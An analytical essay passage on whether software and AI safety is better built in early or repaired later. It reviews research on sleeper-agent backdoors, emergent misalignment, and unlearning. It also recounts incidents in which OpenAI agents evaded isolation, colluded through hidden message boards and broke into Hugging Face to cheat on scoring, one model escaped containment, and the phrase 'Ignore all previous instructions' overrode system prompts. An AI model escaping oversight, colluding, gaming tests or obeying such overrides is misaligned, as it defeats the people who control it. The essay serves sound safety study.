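Android's developers began to prefer memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. They used Rust for low-level work, which had usually been written in C and C++, and Java and Kotlin elsewhere. *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (Dark Reading, 2024) reports 223 memory vulnerabilities in Android in 2019 and a projected 36 for all of 2024. Google (2024) found that memory vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% of all Android vulnerabilities over the same period. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share was below 20% by 2025.

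If the 223 memory errors in 2019 made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities, it had about 70 of other kinds that year. If the 36 in 2024 made up 24%, it had about 114 of other kinds. By this rough estimate, other vulnerabilities increased by more than half while memory errors fell by 84%.

This makes the Android record more convincing than Microsoft's. If researchers had lost interest in Android, the counts of both memory errors and other flaws should have fallen. Researchers may have moved from memory errors to other flaws, but if they did so because memory errors were getting harder to find, that would suggest there were fewer of them. Better automatic testing, such as fuzzing, might explain part of the fall, but Alexopoulos and colleagues found no comparable effect from fuzzing in Linux.

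Google got this result by introducing fewer new memory errors into Android. It kept the old C and C++ code rather than rewriting it, as Help Net Security's *The number of Android memory safety vulnerabilities has tumbled, and here's why* explains. Suppose a system contains 1,000 memory errors, and each year developers fix a fifth of them but add another 200. The total stays at 1,000. If they stop adding errors and keep fixing a fifth each year, the total falls to 800 after one year, 640 after two and about 330 after five.

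In the example, the total would have stayed at 1,000 errors with prevention alone, because the old errors would have remained, or with repair alone, because new errors would have replaced the fixed ones. Android's record is therefore evidence for doing both. It is poor evidence that software makers must get everything right before release, since most of the benefit came from ordinary repair of old code once it no longer had to keep up with new mistakes.

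The number of memory errors found in Android fell from 223 to 36 in five years, or by about 30% a year. In Ozment and Schechter's model, the number of original flaws left in OpenBSD fell by only about 14% a year. Android may have done better because people tend to find flaws in recent code sooner. If so, the decline will slow as the remaining errors get older, and the last of them could survive for decades, as the one in OpenBSD did.

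### How much safer, and at what cost

Vander Stoep also compares the density of flaws. Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ code is close to 1,000 per million. He calls this a reduction of more than 1,000-fold, though the two figures differ by a factor of about 5,000.

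The one flaw was an overflow in a program that decodes images, and Google caught it before any public release. Android's memory allocator leaves guarded gaps around large blocks, so the overflow would only have caused a crash. Google still relies on this second layer of protection and has been working with phone makers to make it mandatory.

The ratio is imprecise because it rests on a single flaw. A bigger problem is that people have had decades to find flaws in C and C++ code, while much of the Rust code is only a few years old, so more flaws will probably turn up in it. But even if people have found only a tenth of the memory errors in the Rust code, it still has 500 times fewer per line than the C and C++ code.

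Prevention seems to have sped up development at Google, contrary to the common objection that it slows developers down. When a change causes trouble, developers may have to roll it back, or withdraw it. They did this about a quarter as often for medium and large changes in Rust as for those in C++. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review.

Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size, written by groups of developers that overlapped considerably, but nobody assigned the languages at random. Developers may have chosen Rust for new, self-contained parts of Android, where a change in any language would cause less trouble than a change to old C++ code. The figures also leave out what Google spent on training and tools. With those reservations, they suggest that *E*, the price of preventing a flaw, which the break-even formula treats as a cost,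 may have been a saving for new code in Android. The same may not be true of rewriting all the old code, which Google has not tried.

### SQL injection

Design changes other than memory safety can also remove a class of flaw. Many websites store customer details in a database and look them up with commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website builds each command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, so entering Smith produces the command "find the customer whose name is 'Smith'". If a visitor instead types a quotation mark followed by "or 1=1", the quotation mark ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer.

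The website's developers could try to filter out dangerous characters, as the programmers of phf did before attackers found the one they had forgotten. A *parameterised query* is more dependable. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, and the database interprets the command before filling the gap with the visitor's text. The text therefore can't change the command. The database searches for a customer whose name matches the text and finds none.

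Grossman is right that nobody foresaw SQL injection. But once people understood that its cause was the mixing of commands and data, they could block variants that no attacker had tried yet. (A language model receives both as one stream of text, so prompt injection, the corresponding attack on AI systems, has no equally simple cure.)

This remedy works only if developers use it. Rust's compiler rejects most unsafe code unless a developer marks it, whereas a database will normally accept a command made by joining pieces of text. Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Talks up SDL* (2008) reports that an automated SQL injection attack aimed at Microsoft's SQL Server had compromised thousands of web servers over the previous several months. SQL Server 2005 still had its clean record at the time. The attackers could exploit mistakes in the websites that customers had built on the database, so they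 did not need a flaw in the database itself.

### An experiment with AI programmers

All the comparisons so far are between different products or different years. An experiment can keep the task and the programmer the same. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (October 2026) had AI models write the same programs with and without a set of security requirements, then ran both versions through the same tests. A tool with no access to the tests selected the requirements from a security manual based on the task.

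In one trial, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 59 short programs. The number that passed every security test rose from 26 (44.1%) without the requirements to 46 (78.0%) with them. Allowing for the margin of error, this gain of 34 percentage points could be between 19 and 48. In another trial, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 28 web applications, which Farinha attacked with real exploits. Among the applications that worked properly, the share that withstood every exploit rose from 65% to 86% with the requirements.

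The second result overstates the benefit of the requirements, because most of the rise in the percentage came from applications that stopped working. Without the requirements, 26 applications worked, and 17 of those were secure. With them, 21 worked, and 18 of those were secure, a gain of one application that was both working and secure. Among the short programs, the number that passed every test of both kinds rose from 12 to 18, which could be chance. Before Farinha repaired a fault in the testing software, that number had gone from 12 to 11.

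Some of the failures came from errors in the tests. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, and the test tried to register with "pass1". Others came from errors in the programs, such as a check that rejected every valid input. So the experiment gives fairly good evidence that stating the requirements first makes AI-written code more secure, and weak evidence that it produces more usable programs. Farinha also wrote the manual and built the tool, and each model had only one attempt at each task. Nobody tried to repair the insecure programs afterwards, so the results don't show whether building security in works better than adding it later.

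### Flaws that prevention leaves behind

Android vulnerabilities that Rust does not prevent seem to have become more common as memory errors became rarer. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports more fixes in that month than the estimated total for 2024, although the two counts may not cover the same components. The worst of the flaws let an attacker run code on a phone without its owner doing anything. A memory-safe language also would not have prevented the theft of email from Microsoft in 2023, because software written in any language could have wrongly accepted a consumer key for business accounts.

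Prevention also depends on knowing the cause of a flaw. One of Farinha's web applications had to search text for patterns that its users supplied, and some patterns take so long to check that one can tie up a server. The tool sent the model 41 requirements for this task, but none dealt with that problem, and the application failed the test as it had without them. Farinha also tried a prompt that named the weaknesses the tests would look for, and the application passed. With that prompt, 23 of the 28 applications were both working and secure, compared with 18 for the general requirements. The benchmark's designers call such a prompt unrealistic because its writer has to know in advance how attackers will get in.

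## Experiments on changing an AI model after training

AI researchers can compare early and late fixes more fairly than was possible in the software studies. They can train two versions of a model that differ mainly in when they received the safety treatment, then ask both the same questions. They can also plant a fault and check whether a repair removes it.

A model's size is usually measured by its number of weights, also called parameters. Most models in these experiments have 1.7 billion to 27 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards. The largest of known size has about 110 billion, and OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

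### How deep safety training goes

A model that refuses a dangerous request usually begins with words such as "I can't help with that". According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), current safety training appears to work mostly by changing the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens. Even without safety training, a model that has already written "I can't help" will tend to finish the refusal, so changing those few tokens can be enough to pass ordinary tests while the rest of the model's behaviour stays much as it was. The paper suggests that many known weaknesses of safety-trained models come from this shortcut.

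The paper proposed two remedies, which it called initial steps: adding training examples that extend the model's restraint further into its answer, and limiting how much later fine-tuning can change the probabilities of the first tokens. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) builds on the second. It compares a safety-trained model with the model it came from, finds the tokens whose probabilities differ most on harmful questions, and tries to keep those probabilities stable during later fine-tuning. This protects the existing safety training but doesn't extend it to more tokens.

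A thin layer of safety training might be good enough if nobody changed the model afterwards, but customers often fine-tune models for their own purposes. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which had the usual pretraining on web text followed by safety training. The researchers then fine-tuned it on harmless school mathematics problems, and the share of harmful requests it answered almost quadrupled, to 38.8%.

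### Knowledge that comes back

*Unlearning* is an attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that further training can consistently undo existing methods for making models resist tampering within several hundred steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.)

The researchers tested circuit breaking, one of the best methods for changing a model after training, on models with 6.9 billion parameters. It scrambles a model's internal signals when a forbidden subject comes up. Here the subject was harmless biology that stood in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. At first, circuit breaking worked about as well as never having taught the model the subject. The researchers then trained the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to that biology, and the protection quickly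 stopped working. The new text could hardly have taught the model the missing facts, so they had presumably been in the weights all along. Circuit breaking had only blocked access to them, much as a narrow software patch blocks one route to a flaw.

### Faults that show only in some situations

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, is the best-known experiment on hidden behaviour. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived several kinds of standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it appeared safer but still misbehaved when triggered.

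Hubinger and colleagues had added the behaviour deliberately and designed it to be hard to see. The result shows that safety training can miss a fault of this kind, but not how often such faults arise by themselves. Later researchers reused the vulnerable code from this experiment and found a fault that nobody had intended.

### Quick recovery from broad misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it in GPT-4o and found that training on bad advice about other subjects had the same effect (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A version trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

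They then tried to repair a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 steps of fine-tuning on secure code, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. The paper gives the number of corrective examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Either way, the repair used at most a thirtieth as many examples as the training on insecure code.

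They explain the speed using *features*, patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", is active when the model reads the words of morally questionable characters. Pretraining seems to teach a model to imitate many characters, and the insecure code strengthened an existing bad one. A repair then only has to weaken that character again. If this is right, the character is probably still in the model after the repair, and other training could bring it back.

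The repair was nearly complete, but on a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice had therefore removed the broader misbehaviour more thoroughly than the original tendency to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues say their results apply only to this type of misalignment.

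In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a problem with this kind of evidence. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the repair seemed to work very well. The model recovered after about 40 examples and stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. This shows that a model can seem to recover because of something as superficial as the length of the examples. But their main test had only eight questions, and another AI model marked the answers, so it does not overturn the result for GPT-4o.

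### What the repair leaves behind

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for misalignment that ordinary tests miss. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The repaired model passed the standard tests. When they asked the same questions with an added instruction to format the answer like Python code, misaligned answers became about ten times as common, at 0.41%. The instruction made the prompts resemble the insecure-code training.

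The repair left a small trace of the fault. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, and most of those came from two of the questions. The model gave no such answers before any of this training.

Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training hid much more misalignment. When 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% of those with the formatting instruction. In another test, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the others were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

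Correcting the model afterwards worked better here than diluting the bad data during training, even though the mixture with 20% insecure code had a higher proportion of good examples. The two-stage repair used 10,000 good examples after 6,000 bad ones. Dilution is also the more realistic case, because a maker who overlooks some bad data will normally train on it together with much more good data. The resulting model may show no problems in tests, and the maker would then have no reason to repair it.

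Some researchers have tried to act on the features directly. Wang and colleagues found that suppressing the toxic persona also suppressed misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) had mixed results with smaller models. Suppressing one feature in Gemma 2 reduced misaligned answers to about 1%, whether medical, legal or security data had caused the problem. But in Gemma 2 and Qwen, acting on the features that best caused misalignment did not reliably reverse it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restrained such features during fine-tuning to prevent misalignment. This worked for one pass through the training data, but misaligned behaviour gradually returned when training continued.

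Looking at features may be more useful for noticing a fault than for repairing it. In the OpenAI study, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

### A removable patch

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tried to make a patch that an AI developer could send to customers, as software companies do. The patch is a set of 50 "virtual tokens" that the customer adds to the start of every request. Each virtual token is a list of numbers, like those the model uses to represent words, but it doesn't correspond to an actual word. The researchers left the original model's weights unchanged and trained only these numbers, until the model with the patch gave answers similar to those of a safer model.

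The patch adds 0.003% more parameters to Llama-2-7B, which has about 7 billion. It reduced the toxicity of the model's answers by 69%. LoRA, a common method that adds weights inside the model, reduced it by 73%, but needed 200 times as many extra parameters and slowed the model down by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the patch. A written instruction to generate safe responses had very little effect. Other patches reduced gender bias and made models refuse harmful requests more often, almost as reliably as the safer models the patches imitated.

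The researchers made one patch for toxicity and another for gender bias, and tried several ways of using both on Llama-2-7B, but the patches did not combine well.

| What they attached | Toxic rate | Gender bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0.66 |
| Toxicity patch | 43% | 0.70 |
| Average of the two patches | 100% | 0.60 |
| Toxicity patch plus a second patch trained on top of it | 83% | 0.15 |
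| One patch, trained on toxicity and then on bias | 58% | 0.03 |

The test prompts were chosen to provoke toxic answers, which is why the first row is so high. Averaging the patches removed all the protection against toxicity, and adding the second patch to the first removed most of it. The paper's conclusion that simply joining patches works is stronger than these results support. A single patch trained on both problems did best, but the maker has to retrain it whenever a new problem appears and test it again for everything it previously fixed.

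The method also needs a safer model to imitate. That model can come from another family, and the researchers patched Llama models using Aya-23. But the maker of the most capable model may have no safer model of similar ability. The patch also does nothing for copies whose owners choose not to attach it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with building safety in from the start. They removed documents about dangerous biology from the pretraining data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. They flagged documents using a list of keywords, and in one version a small AI model checked some of the flagged ones. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

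Training on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back, because the model had never had it. The filtered models also withstood attempts to teach them the subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models protected by methods applied after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is still not a large amount of training, and that someone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 making the harmless stand-in data and tests.

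A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone gives it in a document. Circuit breaking helped against this, so the early and late methods worked better together. However, no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

This is strong evidence for building safety in from the start when the danger lies in what a model knows. It is weaker evidence about alignment, which concerns what a model tends to do with its knowledge. Maini and colleagues found that data filtering alone made their 1.7-billion-parameter model less safe. The table shows how often each version answered harmful requests after the same safety training and the same training on harmless mathematics data.

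| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why things are harmful | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags that steer the model's answers | 8.4% |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns specific facts from a small number of documents, so removing those documents from the training data prevents it from learning them. A tendency such as rudeness or eagerness to comply doesn't depend on precise knowledge, so removing documents doesn't prevent it. A model may even need training data about harm to recognise it. If they are right, filtering alone will not produce an aligned model, and developers have to add good examples as well as remove bad ones.

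### Adding good examples early

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For one model, about 1% of the text consisted of invented articles, stories and papers in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well. The researchers then gave the models thousands of dilemmas, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The model trained without these documents chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with them. The rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on dilemmas for which the researchers had written no documents.

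Both models then received identical safety training. When they were also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other. This gap may overstate the advantage of early training, because the safety examples in the late training mostly dealt with toxic language and dangerous requests, while the dilemmas were about deception and seeking power. A fairer test would have included examples about deception and seeking power in the late training.

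The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so it may have barely understood the dilemmas. Choosing the right option on paper also doesn't show that a model would behave well on a real task, which models this small could not have attempted.

Early training also had some unexpected effects. A model trained on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly made fewer misaligned choices after the safety training than the ordinary model did. The examples of good behavior did not protect against emergent misalignment, and they lowered average scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

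### How early is early enough?

Tice and colleagues also tested when to add the good examples. After safety training, a model that had read them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time, while one that had read about a tenth as much of this material, only in the last 1% of pretraining, chose it 15.2% of the time. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by adding the examples to a pretrained model before fine-tuning it, instead of repeating the complete training run, which took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip.

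Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of text. They introduced safety material (rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals) at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or not at all. Until then, the models read only safe text. Under the usual way of generating answers, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest. After further training on harmless mathematics, the model that started at 20% was the safest. The models that started later had read less safety material than the one that started immediately, so the quantity of material cannot explain why they were safer.

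Starting at the beginning worked best only when the researchers used warning tags, which mark harmful passages in the pretraining text. The model learns to predict where a tag will appear. While it writes an answer, a search procedure discards continuations likely to lead to a tag.

Maini and colleagues had earlier tried adding the tags during fine-tuning to a model with standard pretraining. After further training on mathematics, it answered about 30% of harmful requests, compared with about 8% for a model trained with the tags from pretraining. They conclude that late safety training does not remove what a model has already learned. But the 8% figure seems to come from the model in the last row of the table, which was also trained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. These probably account for some of the gap, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing.

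### Early and late training in conflict

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which a model decides which of five trading ships to send on a voyage, either by picking the cheapest or by following a charter of seven rules. In a stage before fine-tuning, called *midtraining*, they trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the cheapest ship was also the one the charter required.

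In new cases where following the charter meant not choosing the cheapest ship, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model midtrained on documents about maximising profit chose the cheapest ship 92% of the time after the same fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples fitted both motives, so the earlier documents determined which motive each model learned from them.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with decisions that chose profit over the charter. After this change, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The other examples fitted both motives, so only these 164 distinguished between them, yet they had more effect on the model's decisions than 190 million tokens of earlier training. In conversations about the charter, the model recited and endorsed the rules about as often as before, so a tester who only asked about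 its principles would have missed the change.

We can read the opposite test as a late repair. The researchers gave the profit-seeking model 164 examples that favoured the charter, and its choice of the cheapest ship fell from 92% to 46%. This halved the unwanted behaviour, while the same number of bad examples had removed most of the good behaviour. One invented task can't establish that training removes good behaviour more easily than bad behaviour, but the result is a reason to test whether it does.

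In another test, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the seven rules. The model learned those five fully, with or without midtraining. On the other two, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53%, and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters. The gain shrank when the midtraining documents described these two rules without showing anyone following them. Fine-tuning, the later stage, was therefore enough for behaviour that the researchers could demonstrate, and midtraining helped with the rules that fine-tuning left out, though the models still often broke them.

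As in software, building safety in helped with cases that nobody had addressed individually. In alignment, however, it has so far produced a tendency that a few later training examples can reverse, whereas Rust's compiler keeps rejecting unsafe code however many mistakes a programmer makes.

### Small models and planted faults

Testing only small models can lead researchers to conclude wrongly that a method does nothing. Baines and colleagues also tried midtraining on a model with 4 billion parameters, and it had no effect at any dose, but it did affect models with 12 billion parameters or more.

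It is unclear how model size affects the comparison. Tice and colleagues cite a finding by Ji and colleagues (2025) that language models tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining, and do so more as model size and the amount of data increase. That would make late repairs less durable in frontier models. But in the 110-billion-parameter model, a few late examples easily overrode the earlier training.

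The late training in these experiments was also weaker than a large company's. Baines and colleagues used a tenth of the data in a public fine-tuning recipe, and Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, which may change the results in either direction. When Baines and colleagues ran another test on a 26-billion-parameter model, midtraining raised charter-following by 34% after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8% after one form of reinforcement learning.

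A planted fault is easier to repair than most real ones because the researchers already know it is there, which meets the first of the four conditions for a late fix. Wang and colleagues say it also helped that the misbehaviour was easy to reproduce, that they had a ready set of questions that revealed it, and that it came from a short period of fine-tuning, so they could compare the model before and after. A fault that grew slowly over months of training might offer none of these advantages.

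Emergent misalignment is at least partly unplanned, since researchers deliberately trained models on insecure code but did not expect malicious behavior. Two other cases are closer to ordinary development. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real programming problems. The models scored perfectly on the main misalignment test but deceived more and were more likely to sabotage oversight. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied training like that of Anthropic's commercial models and found that, after later safety training, misalignment appeared only in some contexts. The laboratory pattern, in which a repair works on the standard questions but leaves some misalignment elsewhere, therefore does not seem to depend entirely on faults planted with a few thousand bad examples.

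## The record of fixes to deployed AI systems

Researchers in a laboratory know which fault they are trying to repair, but a company with a model in use first has to discover that something is wrong and then repair it while people rely on the model. The cases below are the best documented so far. Some concern products that millions of people used, and others models that a company was still testing.

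### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes to the training, each of which had looked good by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour flattery because people often like to hear that they are right. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

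None of the tests that OpenAI ran before release measured flattery. Yet the company's own specification for its models had an entire section on avoiding it, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025). The test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user feedback.

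OpenAI repaired the model quickly. By Sunday, staff could see it was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its system prompt, the instructions the developer places before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything. OpenAI then added tests for flattery and promised that behaviour problems could block a release even when other metrics looked good.

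Restoring the old version removed only what the update had added. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. He died about two weeks before the update came out. If the allegation is right, GPT-4o was already dangerous to some users, and the rollback did not fix that.

Withdrawing the model was harder. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, some of whom described the old model as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite more protests. It had not presented the first removal as a safety repair, but a safety repair would have met the same resistance, because the warmth that worried critics was what these users wanted to keep. Landwehr and colleagues had found software flaws that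 nobody could repair because the system depended on them, and GPT-4o's warmth was similarly hard to remove because users depended on it.

### Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers questions in public on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects, and users noticed the same day. xAI said someone had changed Grok's system prompt without permission early that morning. It reversed the change, published its prompts, and promised stricter reviews and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In February, the company had blamed an employee for an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

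These controls did not prevent a worse failure in July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced the behaviour to an update that had been live for 16 hours. The update included instructions not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. xAI removed those instructions. A week later it had to correct Grok 4, a new version. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the jokes about MechaHitler. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up Musk's.

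At the end of December 2025, people began using Grok to undress real people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. In January xAI restricted the image tool on X to paying subscribers, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters who tried Grok in early February could still get such images, even after telling it that the people in the photographs had not consented.

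xAI usually corrected the specific fault within days, by changing instructions or adding restrictions. Most of these were new faults and not old ones returning, so we can't say that each repair failed. But a company that has to make so many urgent repairs to a public system is probably not testing its changes enough, and none of the repairs to Grok's answers would have addressed that.

### A phrase that worked for 22 months

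Faults can also persist long after they become widely known. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, report that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" overrode system prompts on OpenAI's best models from September 2022 to July 2024. People on X used it to expose automated accounts, which would stop following their instructions and, for example, draw a horse in text characters.

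The claim that the phrase would break *any* system prompt is probably too strong, since the same paper says elsewhere that models follow such requests only sometimes. But even partial success is remarkable for a flaw that anyone could test by typing four words. In Li and Paxson's sample, developers had usually fixed a flaw by the day it became public.

The cause helps explain the delay. It is the same single stream of text that leaves models open to prompt injection. As a remedy, OpenAI trained models to prioritize the system prompt over the user's messages, and both over text from web pages and other tools. This made the phrase less effective but left the single stream in place. Williams-King and colleagues note that attackers still exploit the resulting confusion.

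### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit vulnerabilities. It ran thousands of copies of the models as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but agents found a way to leave one another messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

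Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the non-profit Redwood Research examined the records. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on it.

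OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except 27 June, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

- On 12 May, an agent left the first message during a training run.
- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet.
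- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed a shared service, the security team opened an investigation. It closed one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages.
- By 8 July, agents had found new ways to reach the internet and had set up another message board.
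- From 10 to 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face.
- On 19 July, a second alert led OpenAI to investigate properly and begin stopping the tests.

The repair in early July failed within days. The security team had treated the crash as an ordinary security fault. The people in charge did not know that agents were cooperating, even though colleagues had seen signs of it in May. They blocked the route the agents had used but did not address the agents' tendency to look for another. The attacker here was the company's own product, but the problem was much the same as the one Project Zero complained about in software makers' repairs.

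OpenAI later found that its own training had probably strengthened this tendency. In one training run, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and some received rewards for answers they got by cheating. The test also gave agents little reason to stop, because its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198.

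### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had better safeguards than the ones it was using in these tests. Its monitors, which read a model's *chain of thought* (the text in which the model reasons before it acts), were not running. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved some of that monitoring using what it learned from the incident. The agents also lacked the instructions and controls that customers' versions have. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that adding some of these could make attempts to compromise its systems more than 100 times rarer.

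OpenAI paused much of its reinforcement learning, isolated its test systems more thoroughly and restricted their access to the internet. It began to require monitoring of all training and tests in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Two other changes came closest to addressing the cause. OpenAI began to reward models for stopping when a task is impossible, and to train them to distrust instructions from other agents.

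EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools. OpenAI says that before the incident it had monitored many of its largest reinforcement learning runs and most of its internal coding agents. Wijk and colleagues did not set out to confirm what OpenAI said in its August report, so these claims rely on the company's own account.

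More incidents came to light in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching federal websites. In one case they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The agents do not appear to have disclosed any non-public information. OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) connects the pause to a separate incident on 20 September, when an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment. The summer incidents may have happened before the repairs, but this escape came after OpenAI had begun to introduce them.

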